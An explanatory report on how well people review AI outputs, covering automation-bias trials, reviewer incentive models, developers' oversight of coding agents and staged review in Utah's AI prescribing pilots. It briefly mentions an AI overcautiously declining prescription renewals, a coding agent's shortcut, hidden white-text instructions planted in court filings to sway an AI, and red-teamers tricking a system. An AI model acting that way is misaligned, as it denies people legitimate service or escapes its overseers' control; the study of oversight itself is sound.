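Researchers knew long before these trials that adding a person to an AI system could make it worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, but not when it was the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments used simple classifiers from before today's language models and that their results varied enormously. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular use of a current model.

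*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. Drawing on similar evidence, Green argued that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight anyway, he argued, gives false reassurance and lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms, while the official at the end of the process takes the blame. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it. The Los Angeles study is a small example of such evidence, and it suggests that his conclusion does not apply to every task.

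Automation bias is one reason oversight fails. Most of the newer trials that measure it use doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the AI, those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

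Evidence that appears to support the AI's answer can strengthen the bias. Chanda and colleagues examined 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Sources also made physicians more willing to accept correct answers, so removing the sources would not necessarily help. In Los Angeles, software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the filings before the assistant used it. This makes invented evidence less likely, but a real quotation may still not prove the point it is cited for.

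People may also be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. If an organisation asks its reviewers whether the AI's suggestions are useful, their answers may therefore reflect how often they changed their minds rather than whether those changes were correct.

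A catch rate should count only the outputs that were wrong, since otherwise an accurate AI makes its reviewers look vigilant. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), for example, wrong AI predictions led pathologists into error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, which appears to show almost no automation bias. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled pathologists in about a tenth of the cases where it could have, which is still a good result.

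In ordinary work, reviewers can miss many AI errors, even dangerous ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final medical record. Doctors stopped at most 42% of these errors, although they had more reason to look for them than for any others.

Better warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested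 the two cues together, so it is unclear which one mattered. The traffic light is an automated review that directs a person's attention, like the flags that made checks on food benefits cheaper in Chohlas-Wood's simulation.

### Correcting an error after finding it

When a reviewer spots an error, the feedback she gives affects whether it gets fixed. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems one stage at a time. When a system made its first serious mistake, they let it continue without feedback, told it only to reject the decision and reconsider, or told it what was wrong, what to do instead and why. The specific correction fixed 73.6% of the 150 mistakes that physicians had assessed, while the bare rejection fixed 24.8%. A reviewer who can only click "reject" may therefore get another wrong answer, which she also has to catch.

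Even the specific corrections had side effects. In 30.2% of cases, the system introduced a new and potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. The reviewer has to check what the AI does with her correction, which adds to the work of review.

Chen and colleagues also found that an AI can make dangerous decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis. In 55.2% of the cases from one hospital where the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of these failures, the AI left out urgent measures or settled on a diagnosis too soon. A doctor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would have approved all of these cases.

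### How developers review the work of agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents in their daily work. Experiments, by contrast, usually give reviewers a fixed set of outputs and time to look at them. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

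The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must not delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it while it worked. They spent most of their remaining effort reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it. When they asked the agent to fix something, they had to read everything again, since it might have changed other parts of the program.

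To save time, many developers judged the code by the agent's plan. This works only if the agent follows the plan. A plan would not have revealed the shortcut the agent took in Passi and Singh's fruit-fly example. Other developers relied on tests, which they can easily rerun after every change. But tests detect only the errors somebody thought to test for, and some developers had the agent write the tests as well. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code.

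Developers also skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd, which can reveal a missing file but is unlikely to reveal a subtle mistake. The riskiest habit was trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where reviewers are least able to notice errors. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two models can make the same mistake.

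Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer approved every line because colleagues planning to connect their own systems to the code needed someone who knew exactly how it worked. For prototypes, several were willing to let the agent run with little scrutiny, which is sensible when nobody depends on the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviews cannot show how many errors got through. Records from companies that relaxed code review are better evidence of that.

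### When review helps, does nothing or does harm

Three of the studies allow a comparison of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Merali's figures are grades out of 7, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Study and task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merali: analysis with weaker models | 3.5 | 3.3–3.7 | 4.3 |
| Merali: analysis with the strongest models | 3.5 | 5.0–6.0 | 4.3 |
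| Worledge and colleagues: debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Worledge and colleagues: date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

People added most when the AI was about as good as they were, but the gap in ability does not explain everything. When finding the date of the last payment, the assistant was nine points better than the students, yet their review did not make the results worse, probably because they could check the answer in the filings. The dermatologists and consultants had to rely more on their own judgement, which was worse than the AI's. An organisation that uses a strong AI should ask reviewers to check specific facts against evidence, and to overrule the AI only when they can identify what is wrong.

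Review doesn't improve accuracy if the reviewer always follows the AI, since the output is the same as it would have been without her. She may do this because of automation bias, because she can't judge the subject, or because errors are so rare that she has little incentive to look for them. Review reduces accuracy when she overrules a better system too often, or when her corrections introduce new errors that nobody checks for.

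These failures call for opposite remedies. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may raise the share of errors they catch, but it may also lead them to spoil more outputs that were correct. The traffic lights avoid this problem if they make people more sceptical only where the AI is likely to be wrong. To find out which failure it has, an organisation can keep the AI's original drafts and have an independent expert compare a sample of them with the reviewed versions, without knowing which is which.

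## Why do reviewers stop checking as AI improves, and what keeps them checking?

Reviewers check less as AI improves because they find fewer mistakes. If one draft in ten is wrong, a claims handler who checks them will soon find a mistake. If one in a thousand is wrong, she may read carefully for weeks without finding any, while a colleague who approves everything unread has almost the same record. In 2025, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm must pay people more to keep checking an AI as it becomes more reliable. According to Wharton's summary of their work, a firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

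As AI improves, relying on it alone is sometimes right, because a lower error rate makes review less valuable. Relying on it alone is a problem when a missed error would do so much harm that review is still worthwhile, but reviewers have almost no reason to check properly.

### Paying for accuracy

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model why a firm must pay more for a reviewer's attention as AI improves. The AI's output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e, from 0 (approving without looking) to 1, which the firm cannot observe. Effort costs her c(e), and she catches a wrong output with probability q(e). They assume that she never spoils a correct output, so the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

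In the simplest case, her catch rate equals her effort, so q(e) = e, and effort costs her e²/2, so each extra bit of attention costs more than the last. If the firm pays her R for every correct output, her expected gain per case is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so she stops at e = Rp. For her to catch half of the errors, R must be 5 if 10% of outputs are wrong, 50 if 1% are wrong and 500 if 0.1% are wrong. The effort costs her only 0.125 per case at each of these error rates. Nearly all of her pay is for outputs that the AI got right by itself. If the units are dollars, paying $500 per case to catch half of the errors at p = 0.1% is worthwhile only if each escaped error costs at least about $1 million.

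Yin and colleagues prove two general results. The first applies to risk-neutral reviewers, who care only about their average pay, when that pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. Keeping their effort above a given level requires expected pay of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Spot checks do not avoid the problem, because a reviewer who approves everything will still pass nearly all of them.

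The second result covers any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score or for agreeing with other reviewers. Expected pay must again grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For risk-neutral reviewers, it is proportional to log(1/p). When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/p) triples, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

The proof of this second result also assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate p can do better. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and the firm pays about 82 for each batch of 100 that ends up with no errors, and nothing for other batches. In the simple case, the reviewer again chooses e = 0.5, but her expected pay is about 0.50 per case instead of 50. But the firm has to learn whether all 100 outputs were right, which may mean checking them all again.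 A reviewer who does what the firm wants would also lose the bonus on 39% of batches.

Both results assume that pay cannot be negative. If the firm could fine the reviewer 500 for each escaped error at p = 0.1%, she would have the same incentive as with a reward of 500, and her expected fine would be only 0.25 per case. Few people would accept such a fine for routine work, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence has a similar effect. Incentives based on accuracy may therefore keep working for longer with doctors than with people hired online to label data. But such threats also encourage reviewers to reject anything doubtful, and the model does not count this as a cost.

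### Planting errors

Sentinel items solve the problem by giving the reviewer errors to find even when the AI rarely makes its own. Suppose the firm plants a known error in 5% of cases and pays her a $10 bonus for each one she catches. More effort raises her expected bonus at the rate 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she chooses e = 0.5 whatever p is, and catches half of the sentinels. The expected bonus is therefore 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per case. At p = 0.1%, the bonus is worth paying if an escaped error costs more than $500, compared with $1 million under the reward for accuracy.

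The firm also has to pay her basic wage, produce the sentinels and use 5% of its review capacity on them. If she misses a sentinel, the firm must withdraw it before it takes effect, or it will have refused a real customer's claim as a test. The firm also has to tell reviewers about the scheme, because secret sentinels can measure attention but don't give reviewers a reason to be more attentive.

Companies that label data have long mixed in "gold" questions whose answers they already know. These don't help if the AI answers them as well as it answers everything else, because a reviewer can pass the test by accepting what the AI suggests. So a sentinel has to be a case where the AI's output is wrong.

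Reviewers may learn to recognise sentinels. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected, since these look like the AI's ordinary work. But a firm may not have enough of them, particularly if its AI rarely errs. It can instead create as many sentinels as it wants by altering correct outputs, but these may look odd. Reviewers who can sometimes recognise sentinels still have an incentive to check, but a weaker one. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary-looking case has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always tell, she makes no effort on ordinary cases.

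Another objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues answer that this matters less when most of the work is finding errors, as in proofreading, because the reviewer has to read everything carefully either way. That is a reasonable argument for using planted errors to motivate reviewers, but a weaker one for using them to measure how well reviewers catch real errors. A handler who reads every line may spot an altered payout and still miss that the AI has misunderstood the policy.

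*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio that would reveal this: the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by her miss rate on independently planted errors. If she misses 60% of the AI's errors but only 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2 and her sentinel score greatly overstates the protection she provides. The firm needs experts to find the AI's own errors, so it can probably afford to calculate the ratio only for a sample.

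### Do real people behave like the model?

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated reviewers, who respond to incentives either exactly or with a fixed discount. Experiments with people partly support the theory.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. Recruiters were more likely to rely on the algorithm instead of making an effort themselves when its advice was very good, and experienced recruiters who received the better AI did worse than inexperienced ones. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins draws a different lesson from the experiment. He would take recruiters off simple prediction tasks instead of trying to keep them alert, because they could have been 85% accurate by doing nothing.

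*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found that people tried less when the AI was confident. Participants judged whether statements were true, and trying less made their own judgements only slightly less precise. Their overconfidence reduced accuracy more, because they gave too much weight to their own view. The best arrangement was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the rest to people. But the researchers estimated that if a leading model from mid-2026 replaced the experiment's 2024 model, even this arrangement would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. For tasks like this, Collins's advice may be better than any bonus.

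Paying people more for accuracy does not always make them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who worked without AI scored 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also did not significantly reduce over-reliance among raters who had AI help. The unaided raters may already have been doing their best. The contracting paradox cannot explain their result, because they got about a third of the answers wrong and so had plenty to gain from trying harder.

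The design of a bonus can matter more than its size. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the choice between accepting the AI's answer and working out one's own. Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one pays nothing, and thinking takes effort that the reviewer values at 1 penny. A reviewer who would be right 85% of the time can then rationally accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time, because the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy would earn her only 0.9 pence on average.

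Researchers tested three payment schemes on 180 people, who classified 30 distorted photographs with AI advice. Each scheme paid at most £1.80. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the case themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving a case themselves, but only where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy.

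Sending people only the doubtful cases also reduces the cost of rewarding accuracy. In the simple model, the reward needed per correct output falls from 50 to 5 if 10% of the cases people review are wrong instead of 1%. Wharton's summary therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

Incentives also affect who becomes a reviewer. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review in which reviewers can let AI do the work. Above a certain level of AI capability, less conscientious people accept invitations they would otherwise have declined, and make no effort. The journal finds reviewers more easily, but their average effort falls. Similarly, if more of a firm's staff volunteer for review as its AI tools improve, the firm may not be getting more scrutiny.

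### Small differences in skill, large differences in behaviour

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, each task she delegates brings her the same gain or loss as the one before, so she delegates either all of them or none. A tiny difference in her ability to check can therefore change how she does her whole job.

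In their paper's example, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. If she is fast at the task but slightly too poor at checking to delegate, she does everything herself. If she were marginally better at checking, she would delegate everything and catch about 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate would fall to 74%, so a small gain in checking skill would make her work slightly worse.

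Improving an AI can make results worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. An equally fast worker who can hardly detect errors at all switches from working by hand to delegating everything unchecked, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. She judges the AI correctly, but she gains more from the time saved than she loses from the extra failures, while her employer loses overall.

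The switch is sudden partly because the model assumes that every delegated task is alike. Huang and colleagues show that it becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome to the worker the more she does it. Even so, two handlers with similar training and pay may work very differently, and a team's average catch rate can hide someone who checks nothing. In the model, rewarding checking directly where the firm can observe it increases the number of workers who check. An insurer could, for example, require handlers to record which policy clause and which document support each decision, although a handler could still copy these from the AI's draft.

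### How organisations weaken review

Managers can weaken review without changing anyone's pay by setting a throughput target, because time spent on one case then leaves the reviewer less time for the next. If a target doubles the burden of effort in the sentinel example, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25%. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a tight time limit can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, leaving only delegation with little or no checking.

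Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample properly will catch more errors than requiring approval of everything, though he presents this as a hypothesis to test. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 minutes for 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, then by Lijo's formula, spending one minute on each output catches 3.6 errors, while spending ten minutes on each of 100 outputs catches 1.7. Sampling catches more only if reviewers who must approve everything largely stop looking, or if the errors in the sample reveal others elsewhere.

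When reviewers have too little evidence, errors are harder to find and reviewers put less effort into looking. Suppose reviewers see only the AI's summary, and this halves the chance that a given amount of effort will reveal an error. Because looking is now less rewarding, reviewers in the sentinel example also halve their effort, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 12.5%. For the same reason, better inspection tools are unusually valuable. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

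Reviewers also have less reason to check when they lack authority. If managers usually reinstate the AI's version, a reviewer gains little by finding an error. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend testing whether reviewers can really judge independently, and setting a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions.

Reviewers also lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves. Ghanem cites Bainbridge's observation from four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but in harder situations and with less practice. Bonuses cannot fix this, because a reviewer who tries hard may still no longer know what a wrong answer looks like. Ghanem recommends scheduling regular work without AI, and Wharton suggests periodically taking AI access away. Unaided work is slower, so a firm that relies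 on its reviewers' skill should budget for this time as part of review.

The supply of new reviewers may shrink too. Today's experienced handlers learned to recognise bad decisions by making thousands of decisions themselves. If AI writes every draft, new recruits may never get that practice, and the firm has less reason to hire juniors at all. Catch rates would be slow to fall, because the experienced staff would still be there. If a tenth of them left each year, fewer than half would remain after seven years. How much skill firms will lose is uncertain, but by the time they could measure the loss, they might have few people left to teach the work. A firm can reduce the risk by having juniors decide some cases before they see the AI's draft.

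### Signs of nominal review

Kasneci and Kasneci point out that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the AI is good or the review is ceremonial. An independent estimate of the AI's error rate helps distinguish the two. Suppose experts recheck a sample and find that 2% of drafts are wrong. A handler who changes only 3 drafts in 1,000 has caught at most 3 of about 20 errors, or 15%. Changing more drafts would not prove that she was reviewing well, since the drafts she changed could have been correct already.

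The signs in the table draw on indicators that Ghanem and Kasneci and Kasneci propose. Each sign has an innocent explanation that a manager should rule out first.

| Measure | Sign of nominal review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs changed | Well below the AI's measured error rate | The AI has improved since the last measurement |
| Time per review | Shorter than a competent person needs to read the evidence | The cases are unusually simple |
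| Sentinel catch rate | Low, or falling over time | The sentinels are harder to spot than real errors |
| Cases passed to a senior colleague | Almost none, even among high-stakes cases | Reviewers can resolve the problems themselves |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the AI's answer | Often differs from the AI's, but the reviewer then nearly always adopts the AI's | The AI is more accurate than the reviewer |
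| Accuracy without AI | Falling over time | The test cases have become harder |

If a handler reviews 400 cases a month and 5% are sentinels, she sees 20 sentinels. If she catches 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. So the firm should combine several months of results before it judges one person, though it can judge a whole team sooner.

Most of these measures also become less informative once reviewers have targets for them. A handler can leave a file open to lengthen her review time, or alter a few words to raise the share of drafts she changes. Planted errors are harder to game if reviewers lose credit for false alarms and cannot tell which errors were planted, so a firm that can use only one measure should usually choose this one. Someone other than the reviewers and their immediate managers should keep the list of planted errors.

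## How can an organisation reduce review step by step, and when should it restore it?

An organisation can reduce review in stages. People first approve every output before it takes effect, then check every output afterwards, and finally check only a sample. The organisation should move to the next stage only when it has enough evidence, and it should decide in advance what would make it go back. Nolla Health's pilot of AI acne prescriptions in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, follows this pattern.

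In a Utah pilot, adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions on a phone and scan their face. Within about 15 minutes, an AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

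The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, advancing also requires that physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant. Nolla also lists zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state as requirements. If a severe adverse event happens later, the company must report it within 24 hours and have physicians review every prescription again.

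### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The physicians can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 prescriptions with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%.

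These figures assume that the physicians catch every error. If their catch rate is d, the bound becomes 3/(d·n), so at a catch rate of 60% it is 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. Two physicians who each catch 60% of errors independently would together catch 84%, and the bound after 100 cases would be 3.6%. But physicians will often miss the same errors. The company can use sentinel items to measure the catch rate instead of guessing it.

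Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviewed cases with no errors found if reviewers catch every error, and about 5,000 if they catch 60% of errors. If physicians review only a tenth of prescriptions, collecting that many reviewed cases takes 30,000 to 50,000 prescriptions.

Whether an organisation needs such strong evidence depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose each review costs $20 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If we ignore the correct outputs that reviewers spoil, the cost rule implies that when a mistake costs $200, review pays for itself only if more than about 17% of outputs are wrong, so 100 clean cases are plenty. When a mistake costs $50,000, the break-even rate is about 0.07%, and 500 clean cases are far too few.

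To find how many clean cases it needs, meaning cases in which reviewers find no error, an organisation can divide 3 by the product of its reviewers' catch rate and the break-even error rate. The insurer whose break-even rate was about 1.5% would need about 330 clean drafts in a row. This test is strict, because an AI that gets 1% of drafts wrong is good enough to run without review but has only a 14% chance of passing. The insurer could allow one detected error if it checked about 530 drafts.

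The organisation has to choose the number of cases to check beforehand, though. If it restarts the count after every error and waits for a clean run, even a bad system will eventually pass. An AI that gets 3% of outputs wrong takes only about 670 cases, on average, to produce 100 in a row without an error.

### What agreement with physicians shows

Utah's 95% agreement standard is looser than one that allows no disagreements. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run disagreement rate could still be about 10%. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 7% would have a 29% chance of passing. A standard this loose may be acceptable for mild acne, since two competent physicians can prefer different creams without either choice causing harm.

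The test for hard stops is weaker than it looks, because it depends only on the patients who should be blocked. If 10 of the first 100 applicants should be blocked and the AI blocks them all, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. The state asks for a record across "hundreds of cases". The first 100 patients can supply that only if many of them return, and a repeat prescription is weaker evidence than a prescription for a new patient. Testers can add the missing evidence by submitting invented patients who should be blocked. The state says independent auditors and academic organisations stress-test the guardrails.

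Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The company also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

Utah has live results from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

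Doctronic's AI would fail the standard that applies to Nolla on the first figure and pass it on the second. The first figure is the fairer measure because the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, so the extra opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician reviewing the approved renewals would probably have disagreed with some of them. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review.

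### When past cases stop counting

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the same system handles them. Both could easily change at Doctronic, whose AI declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases and passed them to physicians. The physicians called 31% of these decisions overly cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients might then get their medicine sooner, but the AI would be approving doubtful cases that the earlier version passed to a person, and the 91% agreement rate is no evidence about those cases.

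A new model version raises the same problem for every case, because it may misread something the old version read correctly, even if it is more accurate on average. If the old version had 500 clean cases and the new one gets 2% of prescriptions wrong, the old record would not show those errors. The count of clean cases should therefore restart at zero with each new version.

Utah's published answers do not address model updates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Whether an update needs their signatures therefore depends on how much detail the proposal gives about the model.

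If updates come every few weeks, returning to the first stage after each one could keep an organisation there permanently. The organisation can reduce the amount of review by running the new version on stored cases that people have already reviewed. If it gives the same answer in 2,940 of 3,000 cases, reviewers need to look only at the 60 that changed. Developers must not have used those cases to tune the new version, and the organisation should still review a smaller number of live cases before it resumes reduced review. The method works poorly for AI agents, because each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next. An organisation that rents its model should also ensure the supplier cannot replace the model without notice.

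A system's users can change even when its model does not. Nolla's medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, but a clean record with adults is weak evidence of how well it would serve teenagers. Some users may also learn which answers produce the prescription they want. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team found potential weaknesses when it tried to trick Doctronic's system, though the state judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. Cases from honest early customers would not have exposed those weaknesses.

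The mix of cases matters too. Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 drugs, and the original agreement allowed it to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. A few common drugs could have accounted for most of them. Under the revised agreement, each group of drugs advances only after 250 prescriptions of its own. If reviewers found no errors in those 250 and missed none, the error rate for that group would be below 1.2%.

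### What must exist before prior review ends

Without prior review, some wrong outputs will take effect, so the organisation needs to be able to find them, limit the damage and undo what it can. This requires logs, limits on the AI, a way to roll back changes and a named owner.

A log should record what the AI read, what it produced, which version produced it and what finally took effect. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, gives court cases that show why. A Florida lawyer said he had removed invented authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft still reached the court. Tying each approval to an exact version of the document reveals such a switch. In Connecticut, a litigant hid white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. A log that stored only the visible text would have missed the instruction.

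People who review outputs later also need evidence from outside the file. In another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. Opposing counsel found 39 discrepancies only because they obtained an independent transcript. For acne, the weekly check-ins with patients could provide such evidence.

Limits on what an AI can do reduce what the organisation has to prove. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, not pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The physicians therefore don't need thousands of error-free cases to show that it prescribes the strongest acne drugs safely.

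For some tasks, no practical number of reviewed cases would be enough to show that an AI is reliable. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* mentions an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for at most one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, proving this by testing the whole system would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. Engineers have to test the parts separately instead and restrict what each can do. Another practitioner in the study expected that an underwater vehicle would have to be divided into 250 testable parts, although its customer wanted to run it at the press of one button. The study proposes that an AI's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and trace what it does. That is still a hypothesis, drawn from 18 interviews, but it is a sensible reason not to reduce review just because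 the AI seems good if the logs are still poor.

Rollback means returning the AI, and the people it has affected, to an earlier state. Restoring the AI is easy if the organisation keeps the last approved version ready to run, but it may be only partly possible to undo the effects on people. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, but afterwards a physician can only tell the patient to stop using the medicine. The organisation therefore needs a way to identify and contact everyone who received a similar output.

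Finally, one person has to be responsible for the result. In Utah, each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and Nolla is not allowed to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. That physician also needs to see the error reports and have the power to stop the system without asking the people who profit from it.

### When to restore review

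The organisation should write down its triggers before it reduces review, because later it will be tempted to explain each error away. The triggers in the table extend Utah's rule on severe events.

| Trigger | Review to restore |
|---|---|
| One serious error or missed hard stop | Prior review of everything, plus a search for similar past errors |
| Two or more ordinary errors in a sample of 100 | Prior review of that type of case |
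| A rise in complaints per 1,000 outputs | A larger sample of similar cases, checked at once |
| A new model version | A rerun of stored cases, then prior review of live ones until the new count is complete |
| A new type of case or user | Prior review of that type until it has its own record |

The threshold of two errors reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real rise in the error rate. Suppose the normal error rate is 0.5% and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If one detected error were enough to trigger the alarm, 26% of samples of 100 would trigger a false alarm. With a threshold of two, about 4% would. If the error rate rose to 5%, a sample of 100 would still trigger the alarm about 80% of the time.

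The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain only 20. Even if 5% of prescriptions had errors, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find none in more than half of such samples. At low volumes, an organisation should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

Complaints can arrive before reviewers check the next sample of outputs, but people cannot report problems they do not notice. A patient who would report a rash may never know that another cream would have worked better. A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence for reducing review further.

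### Can an organisation bring review back?

Restoring review requires reviewers, and an organisation may have let them go. If Nolla grew to 5,000 prescriptions a month, reviewing a 10% sample would take 500 reviews, but having two physicians approve every prescription would take 10,000. Unless the company kept that capacity, a serious error would force it to stop prescribing until it found more physicians. Patients who are running out of blood-pressure medicine may not be able to wait that long, though patients with mild acne can.

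An organisation can also lose its protection gradually. Hopkins points out that if experienced staff leave or have to cover too many AI processes, the safeguard has changed even though the risk register still lists "human review". The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned Utah that pilots like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

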